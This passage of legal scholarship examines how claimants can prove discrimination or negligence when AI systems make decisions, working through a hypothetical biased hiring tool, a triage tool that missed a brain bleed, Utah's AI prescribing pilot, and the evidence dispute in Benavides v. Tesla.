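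Brown thought that courts instead compare competing accounts and choose the one that best explains all the evidence. He cited research by the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, who found that jurors make sense of evidence by arranging it into a story. This describes well how people decide cases, but it does not fully answer Klar. Suppose there was a 40 per cent chance that the bleeding blinded Snell, and a 20 per cent chance for each of her three illnesses. The bleeding would be the best explanation but would still probably be wrong. A judge must therefore also decide whether the best explanation is more likely than not to be true.

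I think the inference in *Snell* can be defended against this objection on the facts. Mrs. Snell lost the sight in the eye Farrell operated on, after bleeding so serious that continuing the operation was negligent. Those facts pointed to the operation as the cause, even without statistics. The inference would be much harder to defend if she had lost sight in both eyes several years later.

Brown later became a Supreme Court judge and was one of the three dissenters in *Benhaim*. Using the survival figures only to support other evidence was consistent with his article.

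### The lawyers' lounge in Brampton

In May 2008, two Black lawyers, Selwyn Pieters and Brian Noble, were sitting with a Black law student in a courthouse lounge in Brampton, Ontario. The Peel Law Association reserved the lounge for lawyers and law students. The association's librarian approached the three men aggressively and asked them to prove they were lawyers. According to the Ontario Human Rights Commission, she asked nobody else in the room for identification.

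Ontario's human rights tribunal found that race had been a factor. TheCourt.ca's *Can a Librarian Ever Racially Profile?* reports that the tribunal awarded Pieters and Noble $2,000 each. The Divisional Court overturned the decision in 2012. Law Times' *Court rules law association did not discriminate* quotes the court's view that the tribunal had reversed the burden of proof and left the librarian "trying to prove a negative", that race had not motivated her.

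The Court of Appeal for Ontario restored the awards in *Peel Law Association v Pieters* (2013). Justice Juriansz compared discrimination claims to medical malpractice claims and applied *Snell*. Alexi's *What is the test for establishing prohibited ground in human rights analysis?* quotes his reasoning that only the people accused of discrimination really know why they turned down a job applicant or demanded to see somebody's identification. Relatively little evidence from the claimant is therefore enough to permit an inference, which gives the other side a good reason to explain itself, though the legal burden stays with the claimant.

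Juriansz disagreed that this made the librarian prove a negative. She only had to give evidence of her actual reason, which she knew better than anyone else. According to the law blog Bowenslaw (2013), she had said at the time that she singled out the three men because she knew that everybody else in the lounge was a lawyer. But some of the others were not lawyers, and some were there for the first time, so she could not have known them. She could give no other reason. The Court of Appeal held that the tribunal was entitled to place great weight on this.

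The Divisional Court had also required a "causal nexus" between race and the way the librarian treated the men. The Court of Appeal thought this too strict, because race need only be one factor in the decision. A negligence claimant normally has to prove more, namely that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness.

A claimant who meets the lower threshold can still lose. Alexi's *Does a prima facie analysis need to be conducted* quotes Juriansz as saying that once both sides have presented their evidence, it no longer matters whether the claimant began with a prima facie case. The tribunal must then decide whether discrimination probably occurred.

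### If an AI system makes the decision

Suppose an employer in Ontario uses an AI system to choose which job applicants to interview. The system rejects a Black accountant, who suspects that race played a part. She would probably complain against the employer, which is the deployer. But the employer may have bought the system from a developer and have no idea how it ranks applicants.

This weakens the comparison with *Pieters*, because Juriansz assumed that the party who made the decision knew the reason for it. An employer might say that it honestly does not know, but I doubt this would help it much. The librarian's failure to give a credible reason counted against her, and an employer that cannot explain a rejection has also failed to offer a reason unconnected with race. The employer also chose the system, and could have insisted on access to the developer's test results before buying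 it. A tribunal could take that into account under Lord Mansfield's maxim.

The accountant would still need some evidence of her own. The closest parallel to *Pieters* would be a comparison with another applicant and a false explanation from the employer. She might learn that the system had selected a white former colleague with the same qualifications and less experience. If the employer then told her that a recruiter had read her application carefully, but its records showed that the system had rejected her within seconds, a tribunal might infer that race was a factor. She could show both facts without knowing how the system works.

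Someone turned down for a loan might have similar evidence. If a bank blamed the applicant's low income but had accepted white customers who earned less and had similar debts, the stated reason would look doubtful. It could still be true if the bank had also considered something else, but the bank would need to say what that was.

A test of the system would be stronger evidence. Suppose an advocacy group submits 40 pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name, which in each pair suggests either a Black or a white person. In 28 pairs, the system gives both applications the same score. In ten of the other 12, the application with the "white" name scores higher. If the names made no difference and each of the 12 was equally likely to go either way, the "white" name would score higher in ten or more of them only about 2 per cent of the time. The employer could reply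 that it had changed the system since rejecting the accountant, so the group would need to run the test soon after the rejection or show that the system had not changed.

Overall selection rates are easier to misread. Suppose the system selects 30 of every 100 white applicants but 15 of every 100 Black applicants with similar qualifications. Of the 85 Black applicants it rejects, about 15 would have got an interview if it had selected Black applicants at the same rate as white applicants. The other 70 would have been rejected anyway, so these figures do not show that the accountant probably lost an interview because of her race.

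Under *Pieters*, she may not have to show that. Suppose the system deducts points for living in certain neighbourhoods where most residents are Black. The deduction could be a factor in every rejection of an applicant from those neighbourhoods, even one who would have scored too low without it. She could then have a claim even if she would not have got the interview anyway, although she would find it harder to recover lost wages. The selection rates alone would not prove that the system made such a deduction, but they would call for an explanation from the employer.

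To give a good, specific answer, the employer could produce the accountant's score, the criteria behind it and the score needed for an interview, and show how the system scored similar applicants. Saying that nobody gave the system her race would not be enough, because a neighbourhood, a school or a surname can reveal it. If the developer had tested the system for bias, the employer should produce those results too, provided the tests covered the same version and the same sort of job.

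Some claimants will not have even a little evidence. The Canadian Human Rights Tribunal dismissed a complaint from Williams, a bank worker who believed the bank had discriminated against him over jobs, pay and his dismissal. The bank said he was not qualified for the jobs he applied for and that it had dismissed him to cut costs. The tribunal found too little evidence to infer discrimination. An applicant who knows only that a computer rejected her would probably also have too little evidence.

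She also could not fill the gap just by citing research that found AI hiring systems are often biased. In 2015 the Supreme Court rejected the claim of Javed Latif, a Canadian pilot of Pakistani origin. The aircraft maker Bombardier had refused to train him after the American authorities denied him security clearance. He relied partly on an expert's report about racial profiling in the United States. In *Lessons from Latif*, Agarwal, Lalani and Boutilier advise claimants to link such evidence to the specific facts of their case. For the accountant, that would mean evidence about the system that rejected her, or at least about one that the same developer had built in much the same way.

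## A diagnosis missed by a medical AI: the tests applied step by step

In this hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI triage tool to label head scans urgent or routine, and radiologists read the urgent ones first. One Friday night, Nora Walsh comes in with a severe headache. Her scan shows a small bleed around the brain, but the tool labels the scan routine, and it waits in the queue for 14 hours. Before anyone reads it, a second bleed leaves her with permanent brain damage. The radiologist who then opens the scan spots the first bleed at once.

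An outside company developed the tool and runs it on its own servers. The hospital has the scan, the label and a note of when each arrived. The developer also has the score behind the label, the version history, its test results and other hospitals' reports of missed cases. Walsh sues the hospital and the developer for negligence.

### Bartlett's case for inferring negligence

Benjamin Bartlett argues in *Clinical Negligence in an Age of Machine Learning* (Journal of European Tort Law, 2024) that, in English law, res ipsa loquitur suits patients like Walsh better than the ordinary way of proving medical negligence. English courts normally ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted as the defendant did, and he thinks this question works badly when the mistake comes from an AI system. A doctor who follows a hospital-approved tool will usually have done what other doctors would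 do.

Comparing the tool with a human doctor or another AI system does not help much either. Doctors and AI tools make different kinds of mistakes, and two AI tools that are each right 99 per cent of the time may fail on different patients, so Walsh would not prove much by showing that a rival product would have flagged her bleed.

Res ipsa loquitur lets the claimant start from the harm instead. Bartlett compares the victim of an opaque model to a patient under anaesthetic, who cannot say what went wrong while she was unconscious. English judges have helped such patients while denying that they were using the doctrine. In *Thomas v Curley*, a patient suffered a bile duct injury away from the site of the surgery during an apparently uncomplicated gallbladder operation. The Court of Appeal said this called for an explanation.

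Bartlett would use the doctrine mainly against hospitals. He doubts that English courts will soon hold that developers owe patients a duty of care, because most medical AI only advises clinicians. Walsh has a better argument for such a duty than most patients, since no clinician considered the label before it fixed her place in the queue. Her position is a little like that of the customer in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), who said she had found a snail in her ginger beer. The manufacturer could owe her a duty partly because the café could not have inspected the contents of the opaque bottle. But Bartlett points out that a hospital may sensibly use a tool that makes some mistakes, whereas ginger beer should never contain snails.

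His main reservation is that the doctrine depends on judicial discretion, and he calls it only the "least bad option". Judges might apply it only to the most indefensible errors. Lawyers would then struggle to predict the result of an ordinary claim, which would make claims harder to settle. *Benhaim* supports this worry, because the Supreme Court of Canada let a trial judge decline to draw an inference that she could equally have drawn.

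### Who was in control

Walsh could ask an Irish court on two grounds to make the developer prove that it took proper care. The first is res ipsa loquitur, which requires that the defendant had control and that such accidents do not ordinarily happen with proper care. The second is the exclusive-knowledge principle from *Hanrahan*.

Control is hard to assign because the hospital and the developer share it. The hospital decides which scans to send and whether anyone checks the labels, while the developer decides how the model works and when to update it. Bartlett would treat the hospital as in control, since it can always switch the tool off. He warns that if courts let each defendant blame the other, the patient could have no remedy.

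The best-known answer to this problem is the California Supreme Court's decision in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). In October 1939 Joseph Ybarra had surgery for appendicitis and woke with a sharp pain near his right shoulder, much like Christopher Doherty in Dublin 57 years later. The muscles around the shoulder wasted away. He sued the doctors and nurses who had treated him. They argued that he could not say which of them, or which piece of equipment, had hurt him, and the trial judge dismissed the claim.

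Chief Justice Gibson reversed that decision. He held that every defendant who had any control, or right of control, over Ybarra's body or the things that might have injured him bore "the burden of initial explanation". He described the modern hospital as an integrated system to which many people contribute, and thought that their number was no reason to deny the patient a chance of compensation. The judge at a second trial found against all of the defendants, according to the California Court of Appeal's *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1949).

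Walsh could argue that the hospital and the developer also form an integrated system. Gibson limited his decision to patients who suffer unusual injuries while unconscious during treatment. Walsh was awake, but she could not watch the software sort her scan, just as Ybarra could not watch his operation. A bigger difference is that the people around Ybarra might have seen what happened, while the developer's staff were not there and may have known nothing about Walsh until she sued.

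An Irish court would also have to reconcile this approach with *Rothwell*, which requires the defendant itself to have the knowledge. It could do so by asking each defendant to explain only its own part. The hospital would explain how it chose the tool, whether it tried the tool on its own patients and who watched for missed cases. The developer would explain how it trained and tested the version in use.

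The hospital's role matters because the hospital could too easily blame the software. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that legal responsibility for AI-assisted care must rest on institutional validation. Doctors would have a duty to rely on a tool only if their institution had endorsed it and told them enough to judge when to trust it. A hospital that installed the tool without checking it could be liable even if the developer had been careful.

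Control may also be the wrong focus. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says that control does little to identify cases where a developer was probably negligent, because the developer made the model whether or not the developer was careful. He prefers a newer American version of the doctrine, which applies when accidents of this type ordinarily happen because of negligence by a class of people that includes the defendant.

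### Careful versions also miss scans

Bartlett is too quick to think it will usually be easy to show that a serious, unexplained AI error would not ordinarily happen without negligence, because that phrase can mean two things. Kaye (1979) showed this with two surgical cases from Oregon in *Probability Theory Meets Res Ipsa Loquitur*. In *Dacus v Miller*, a patient's face was partly paralysed after ear surgery, and an expert said that this did not ordinarily occur if the surgeon took care. The court thought that was enough for res ipsa loquitur to apply. In *Brannon v Wood*, where a man came out of an operation paralysed from the waist down, the same court required negligence to be a more likely explanation than any other cause.

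An injury that is rare when people take care may still usually have an innocent cause, as with the crane's dropped loads. Kaye used Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out when the inference of carelessness is sound.

Suppose that developers carelessly tested 10 per cent of the versions in service, and that careful versions miss one urgent scan in every 1,000. Careless versions miss five. If each version reads the same number of urgent scans, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a careless version was behind a particular miss:

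(0.10 × 0.005) ÷ (0.10 × 0.005 + 0.90 × 0.001) = 0.0005 ÷ 0.0014 ≈ 0.36

Suppose 100 versions each read 1,000 urgent scans. The ten careless versions miss five scans each, or 50 in total, and the 90 careful ones miss one each, or 90 in total. Careless versions therefore account for 50 of the 140 misses, or 36 per cent. If they each missed 20 scans instead of five, they would account for 200 of 290 misses, or 69 per cent.

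In this example, careful versions outnumber careless ones by nine to one, so a miss probably came from a careless version only if careless versions miss scans at more than nine times the rate of careful ones. Kaye's example, with the same 10 per cent starting probability and a ninefold difference in risk, gives a probability of exactly 50 per cent.

Even 69 per cent slightly overstates Walsh's case, because it is the chance that the developer was careless with this version, and the version might have missed her scan even if the developer had been careful. If proper testing would have cut the miss rate from 20 per 1,000 to one per 1,000, carelessness caused 19 of every 20 misses. The table shows this adjustment for several rates.

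| Urgent scans missed per 1,000 by careless versions | Chance that a careless version was behind the miss | Chance that carelessness caused the miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36% | 29% |
| 9 | 50% | 44% |
| 11 | 55% | 50% |
| 20 | 69% | 66% |

The results also depend heavily on the assumption that developers tested 10 per cent of versions carelessly, a share nobody is likely to know. If the share were 30 per cent, five misses per 1,000 would be enough to put the chance that a version was carelessly tested at 68 per cent.

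A developer's argument that careful systems also make mistakes therefore depends on the numbers. As with the pallets wrapped in black film, Walsh's best reply would be to tie the miss to a specific fault. Bartlett describes an algorithm that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated people with asthma as lower risk because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used it for triage would have sent home the patients who most needed treatment, or made them wait. If the tool missed Walsh's bleed because of a similar flaw in its training data, her lawyers could argue that a developer who checked the data properly would have found the flaw.

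### The circle, and some ways out of it

Walsh probably does not know any of these rates. The developer has its own test results and the reports from other hospitals, and she needs those records to show that carelessness is the likely explanation. But she wanted the court to shift the burden of proof because she did not have them. Discovery may not solve this. If she obtains the test results, she may be able to prove negligence directly, and the developer can argue under *Hanrahan* that the burden no longer needs to shift. If the court refuses discovery, she cannot show that such accidents ordinarily involve negligence.

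The exclusive-knowledge principle partly avoids the circle, because Henchy did not require the claimant to show first that negligence was likely. He asked who could prove the matter and whether it was fundamentally unjust to leave the onus on the claimant. But a judge would probably not see much injustice if Walsh could prove only that a tool known to make mistakes had made one, so she would be wise to bring some evidence of fault.

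The hospital may have that evidence. Suppose it checks 200 other urgent scans that the same version read and finds three more misses. That result would be very unlikely if the version misses one scan in 1,000, and about 57 times as likely if it misses five in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the version was careless rises from the 36 per cent in the earlier example to about 97 per cent. Walsh would need an expert to say how often well-tested tools miss such scans, but the expert might be able to use published studies. The developer would look for another explanation, such as an old scanner that produces poor images. If that were right, the check would be evidence against the hospital.

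The developer's silence could help her too. Kaye argues that a claimant's failure to offer direct evidence of negligence should count against her only if she could have got it. If the defendant has better access to the facts and offers no evidence, the inference of negligence becomes stronger. Suppose careless developers are three times as likely as careful ones to stay silent. Silence would then raise Walsh's 36 per cent to about 63 per cent. But a developer may ask the judge to dismiss the claim before calling any witnesses of its own, as General Motors did in *Johansson*. At that stage the figure would still be 36 per cent.

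Kaye thought modern discovery procedures would rarely leave defendants with such an advantage. But he suggested that a court might allow an inference of negligence even when the probabilities do not support it. If airliners often crashed despite proper care, for example, the court might still allow the inference to encourage airlines to install recording equipment. The same argument could apply to a developer that chose not to log its model's decisions. However, a careful developer would sometimes have to pay damages, and the court would be using liability to change how companies keep records as well as deciding what happened.

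### What an AI prescriber in Utah leaves behind

Regulators can also have someone other than the developer check the system. In October 2026 Utah added three AI pilot programmes, which cover first prescriptions for acne, repeat prescriptions and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Nolla Health runs the acne service, and physicians review its work in three stages (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

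A patient treated in the first stage should therefore have records of both the AI's recommendation and the physician's decision to compare. In the final stage, most patients will have only the AI's decision, and the company will probably hold the fullest record of it. The reviews could also provide an error rate, but 500 is a small sample for measuring rare mistakes. An AI that made five serious errors per 1,000 prescriptions would have about an 8 per cent chance of making none in the 500 reviewed.

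The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes some rules for the company for 12 months. Anyone physically harmed by the AI can still sue under laws that the agreement has not waived or modified. The agreement also incorporates the company's proposal and safety protocol. An injured patient could compare that protocol with what the company did, much as the claimant in *Kirby* could with the hotel's written procedures.

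Control would be easier to prove than in Walsh's case, because the company offers the service directly to patients rather than through a hospital. But if the company had built its service on another developer's model, it could still lack access to some of the test records.

### What only the developer can prove

Under the exclusive-knowledge principle, Walsh would have to identify an element that the developer is specially able to prove. If she chose the reason the model labelled her scan routine, the developer could reply that it does not know, even with a complete log. On that question, the developer would resemble the insurers' bureau in *Rothwell*.

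She should ask the developer to prove that it took care. It knows which scans it trained the model on, whether it tested small bleeds separately and what it did about earlier complaints. It can prove these things without explaining the model's label. Under *Lindsay*, a defendant can answer in this way, so a court can judge the developer's conduct even if the model is opaque.

Several scholars have made versions of this point. In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey (2020) argued that a claimant can prove fault in a robot accident by inference, without finding a faulty line of code. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), argue that courts can deal with many supposed black-box problems by asking whether the defendant's conduct was objectively reasonable. Bartlett suggests that hospitals might justify their use of AI by explaining how the developer trained a system, why it is reliable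 and which patients it does not suit. A developer could give the same kind of explanation. If the developer knew that the tool was weak on small bleeds, Walsh would want to know whether it had told the hospital.

By the time Walsh sues, the developer may have replaced the version that read her scan, and tests of the new one may show nothing wrong. Bartlett expects medical systems to be locked for now, meaning that they stop learning before hospitals use them and change only when the developer releases an update. If so, only one version was in use on the night of her scan, and the developer should be able to identify it. A locked model's performance could still decline if the hospital began to see different kinds of patients, so the hospital has reason to keep checking it.

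Updates may also strengthen the argument that the developer controlled the tool. The California Supreme Court noted in *Ybarra* that courts treat a bottler as still in control of a bottle that explodes in a shop, if the bottle's condition did not change after it left the bottler. A developer that updates a tool on its own servers has never given up control of it.

Walsh's expert can test the old version if the developer has kept it. Otherwise, the developer will have to rely on records from the time, and the court could ask why it discarded the best evidence of what it supplied.

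### The two steps of causation

Walsh must also prove that the developer's carelessness caused her brain damage. She must show both that a carefully tested version would have labelled her scan urgent and that an earlier reading would have prevented the second bleed.

The developer has no special knowledge of the second step. That step depends on how quickly the hospital could have treated her and how well such patients do, and her own doctors can give evidence about both. An Irish court would almost certainly leave the burden of proof with her, as the Supreme Court did in *Quinn*.

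On the first step, however, Bartlett thinks a claimant could not show how a model would have behaved if its developer had taken more care, and that this would protect developers from liability even if they owed patients a duty. He may be too pessimistic, because the developer can run the same scan through a later version, or retrain the model with more examples of small bleeds and see how it labels the scan. If ten retrained copies all labelled the scan urgent, that would be good evidence that better training would have changed the label. A court might hesitate to order a company to train new models for its opponent, but running one scan through an existing version would cost very little. Walsh could fairly say that only the developer can run these tests.

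A claim that looks strong on each step may still fail when the two are combined. Suppose there is a 66 per cent chance that carelessness caused the miss, and a 70 per cent chance that prompt treatment would have prevented the damage. If the two are independent, the chance of both is only 46 per cent. Judges do not normally multiply probabilities like this, and a judge who found each step probable might well find for the claimant. The hospital's lawyers could still use the arithmetic to argue for a lower settlement.

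### The same claim in Canada

*Fontaine* ended res ipsa loquitur in Canada, so Walsh would not have to meet the doctrine's separate conditions there, but control would still matter as part of the evidence. She would need to show that the fault was probably in the model rather than in how the hospital had connected or configured it.

Her best argument would be that the radiologist saw the bleed at once. A jury can decide that a car should not turn right when the driver steers left, and it might also decide that a triage tool should not classify an obvious bleed as routine. The developer would answer that every model makes some mistakes. If careless versions missed only five scans per 1,000, the developer would probably win that argument, because 36 per cent is well below what a prima facie case requires.

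Walsh would need a radiologist or a hospital manager to explain how a competent department supervises such a tool in her claim against the hospital. *Johansson* suggests that she might not strictly need an expert on testing for her claim against the developer, though she would be unwise to go without one.

On causation, the developer's exclusive knowledge would only make it easier for a judge to draw the inference allowed in *Snell*. That could help with the first step, because only the developer can rerun the scan. It would help much less with the medical question, on which the developer has no special knowledge. A judge might draw the inference more readily against the hospital, though, if its delay had made it impossible to establish when the second bleed happened.

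The two countries differ most clearly if careless versions miss exactly nine scans per 1,000. The chance that the developer was careless with this version is then 50 per cent, so the evidence on breach is evenly balanced. An Irish court that had shifted the burden of proof would have to find the developer negligent, while a Canadian court would have to find that Walsh had not proved negligence.

### Whether AI needs a rule of its own

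Some American scholars want courts to go further than either country does. *Presumptions of AI Malfunction* (Hiller and Sewell, 2025) proposes a rebuttable presumption of malfunction when somebody uses an advanced, opaque AI system to make consequential decisions about individuals. The people best able to explain the decision would then have to do so. Hiller and Sewell work out the proposal for discrimination claims, but Walsh's triage tool seems to meet its conditions. The presumption might not help her much, because she can already prove from the scan that the tool went wrong but lacks evidence that somebody was careless.

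Ramakrishnan's proposal addresses that gap more directly. If a model clearly malfunctions, the malfunction itself would be enough evidence of breach for the claimant to reach a jury. A judge could go further and make the developer prove that it was not negligent. Ramakrishnan would count behaviour as a clear malfunction if it would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or if it violates a clear expectation of safety. He is writing about general-purpose models, and his examples include a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide.

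Walsh's case fits this less well, because a hospital that buys a triage tool expects it to miss some bleeds. She could argue that nobody expects it to miss one that a radiologist sees immediately. That argument would be strong if the developer had sold the tool as a match for specialists, but weak if the developer had warned that it often missed small bleeds and told the hospital to check every label.

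Making negligence easier to prove gives claimants less reason to find out exactly what a company did wrong and to obtain internal documents that may alert regulators and other victims. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks it is unfair to make an injured person pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public. He adds that claimants will look for evidence of serious wrongdoing anyway, because it can increase their damages. That argument is weaker outside the United States because courts elsewhere award punitive damages less readily.

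He also gives a practical reason for helping claimants. Even with the records, they may struggle to find an independent expert, since many people who understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that build them or still own shares in those companies. The problem may be less serious for medical tools, because any experienced radiologist can say whether Walsh's bleed was obvious, although a different expert would have to say whether the developer should have caught the fault in testing.

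Other scholars doubt that AI needs a special rule. In *Rethinking Robot Liability*, Henderson (2026) argues that negligence and product liability are flexible enough for most AI harms and have worked for new technologies before. He opposes making every AI company strictly liable, partly because AI products vary widely in how dangerous they are. Abraham and Sharkey also think ordinary principles can resolve many of the problems AI raises, but they expect different uses of AI to need different rules.

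Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes that manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of their systems, including medical AI, however careful they had been. Walsh would then not need the developer's miss rates or test results, but she would probably still have to prove that an earlier reading of the scan would have prevented her brain damage. The hospital and the developer could argue between themselves about who should bear the cost.

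## Benavides v Tesla: a fatal crash and the dispute over its data

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, the claimants asked for the most detailed record of the crash. Tesla told them it did not have the record, although it was on Tesla's servers. The judge found that Tesla had been negligent but had not hidden the data on purpose. Courts have special rules for parties that lose or conceal evidence, and these differ from a rule that shifts the burden of proof simply because one side holds the evidence.

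### The crash in Key Largo

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that can steer, brake and accelerate while the driver is supposed to stay in control. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was severely injured. Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025) reports that McGee told the police he had looked down and run the stop sign.

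Angulo and the Benavides family settled with McGee and also sued Tesla. The claims that reached the jury were for strict product liability, so the claimants had to prove that Autopilot's design or warnings were defective and that the defect helped cause the crash. They criticised three features of the design: drivers could use Autopilot on roads it was not meant for, the car checked their attention through the steering wheel rather than with a camera, and its emergency braking ignored objects outside the lane.

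In earlier trials over Autopilot crashes, Tesla had sometimes successfully blamed the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Benavides was the first such case in which the victim was a third party. Tesla still blamed McGee alone. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) said that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

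### The search for the snapshot

After a crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer normally packs its data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can turn a snapshot into an augmented video, which shows what the car's systems detected and the commands they sent to the car.

McGee's car uploaded its snapshot right after the crash, and Tesla's headquarters automatically confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard practice. Thadani and Siddiqui also report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that an engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the company's copy, though no court has found that anyone did.

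About two months later, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. Fortune (2018) had reported after an earlier crash in California that only Tesla could read the data stored on its cars. The technician copied some data and told the investigator that it was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

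The Benavides family sued in April 2021 and Angulo in August 2022. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) gives the sequence of what followed:

- In May 2023, the claimants began asking for the crash data and the augmented video. Tesla found footage from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs. It searched its servers for the snapshot under two identifiers, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent it.
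- On 7 March 2024, a magistrate judge told Tesla to produce any further log data and augmented videos that existed. The two sides could not agree on how to put this into a written order. At another hearing in May, Tesla said it had already produced all its log data.
- In August 2024, the claimants obtained the car's computers from the police, who had kept them for five years.
- On 30 October 2024, both sides inspected the computers. Tesla recovered more log data but no snapshot. The claimants' experts then recovered the whole snapshot, along with proof that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash.

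A hacker known online as greentheonly, who takes Autopilot computers apart as a hobby, found the deleted data. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, it took him minutes on a laptop in a Starbucks near Miami airport. Tesla had earlier proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The hacker objected, and an engineer who testified for the claimants explained that turning it on could start automatic updates and put the snapshot at risk.

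The claimants accused Tesla of concealing the snapshot and trying to destroy it. They asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat the car as defective. Tesla admitted having had the snapshot all along, but said it had searched diligently and made an honest mistake. Its lawyer later called the episode a "ridiculous perfect storm".

On 14 April 2025, Bloom refused both requests. She thought Tesla could have been more thorough, but she was "not persuaded that Tesla willfully withheld information or deliberately attempted to destroy evidence". The claimants also had all the data three months before the trial, so the delay had not damaged their case. They had spent extra time and money because of it, however, so she ordered Tesla to pay their expenses for recovering and testing the snapshot.

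### What the jury saw

In the video that the claimants' side made from the snapshot, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. It still plans a path straight through where the couple were standing. The claimants' lawyer said this proved that Autopilot had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer called the same data "amazingly helpful" because he thought it proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

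At 62 miles per hour a car covers about 91 feet per second, so the car detected the SUV less than two seconds before the crash. A warning at that point would have given a man looking for his phone very little time to react. Immediate automatic braking might have done much more, but Tesla argued that no car of the period would have braked for an object outside its lane while the driver was pressing the accelerator. The logs could matter more than the video, because the claimants said the car's radar had picked up the SUV from more than 350 feet away, nearly four seconds before the crash.

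Each side could use the snapshot to support its case, so it did not settle who was to blame. But without it, the jury would have had to guess what the car had detected.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

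Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, partly because of how the claimants had used the dispute over the data. Three witnesses had testified only about that dispute. Bloom had ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the claimants' lawyers argue that it showed a "consciousness of guilt" about the car's defects. Tesla argued that a company's conduct after a crash cannot make a car's design more or less defective. It also quoted one of the claimants' experts, who had told the press that she thought the jury awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up.

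Tesla has a reasonable point, since whether a design is defective does not depend on how the company handles its data. Deliberate concealment would still have been some evidence of a defect, because a company that believed its car was at fault would have more reason to hide the data. But Bloom had already said she was not persuaded that Tesla deliberately concealed anything.

Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On 9 July several groups filed briefs supporting the company. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing bad enough to deserve punishment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending, and there was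 no reported decision by early December.

Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the verdict overturned or the punitive damages reduced, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They rely on a Florida law that caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. The cap is about $128 million if it is based only on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. If it were based on the full $129 million, it would be about $387 million and the punitive award could stand.

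Electrek also states that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Those words appear to come from a separate case in a Florida state court. CleanTechnica (2025) quotes that court's 23 October 2025 finding that Tesla had deliberately disregarded two discovery orders. Tesla had produced 123,000 pages of testing documents four days before the sanctions hearing. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* describes what seems to be the same case, brought by the family of a 19-year-old woman.

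### How courts deal with missing evidence

An adverse inference is a conclusion that a court draws against a party because that party withheld, lost or destroyed evidence, or failed to call a witness. American federal judges can allow one under Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which also provides for other sanctions.

Rule 37(b) applies when a party disobeys an order to hand over evidence. The judge may treat a disputed fact as proved, stop the party from contesting it, or enter judgment against the party. As Bloom explained, the most severe sanctions require more than simple negligence, and usually require bad faith, harm to the other side's case, and a reason to think that nothing milder would work.

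Rule 37(e) covers electronic data that a party should have kept for a lawsuit but lost because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve it. The rule applies only if the data cannot be recovered or replaced, so it would not have covered Tesla's snapshot. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. But the judge must find that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the data before telling the jury to presume that the data was unfavourable to that party.

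Some federal courts used to allow an adverse inference for careless loss of evidence too. According to *Matthew Enterprise, Inc. v. Chrysler Group LLC*, the committee that rewrote the rule wanted to reject those decisions because companies were spending too much on keeping data to meet inconsistent standards. In that case, a business discarded its old emails while changing providers. The judge agreed to sanction it but did not impose the remedy Chrysler proposed.

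Judges sometimes impose the most severe sanction. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) describes a dispute between two self-driving companies, WeRide and AllRide. AllRide left automatic deletion running on its email server and lost all its older emails. It told the court about the loss the night before a hearing on six requests for its documents. The judge struck out the defences of AllRide and two individuals and entered default against them.

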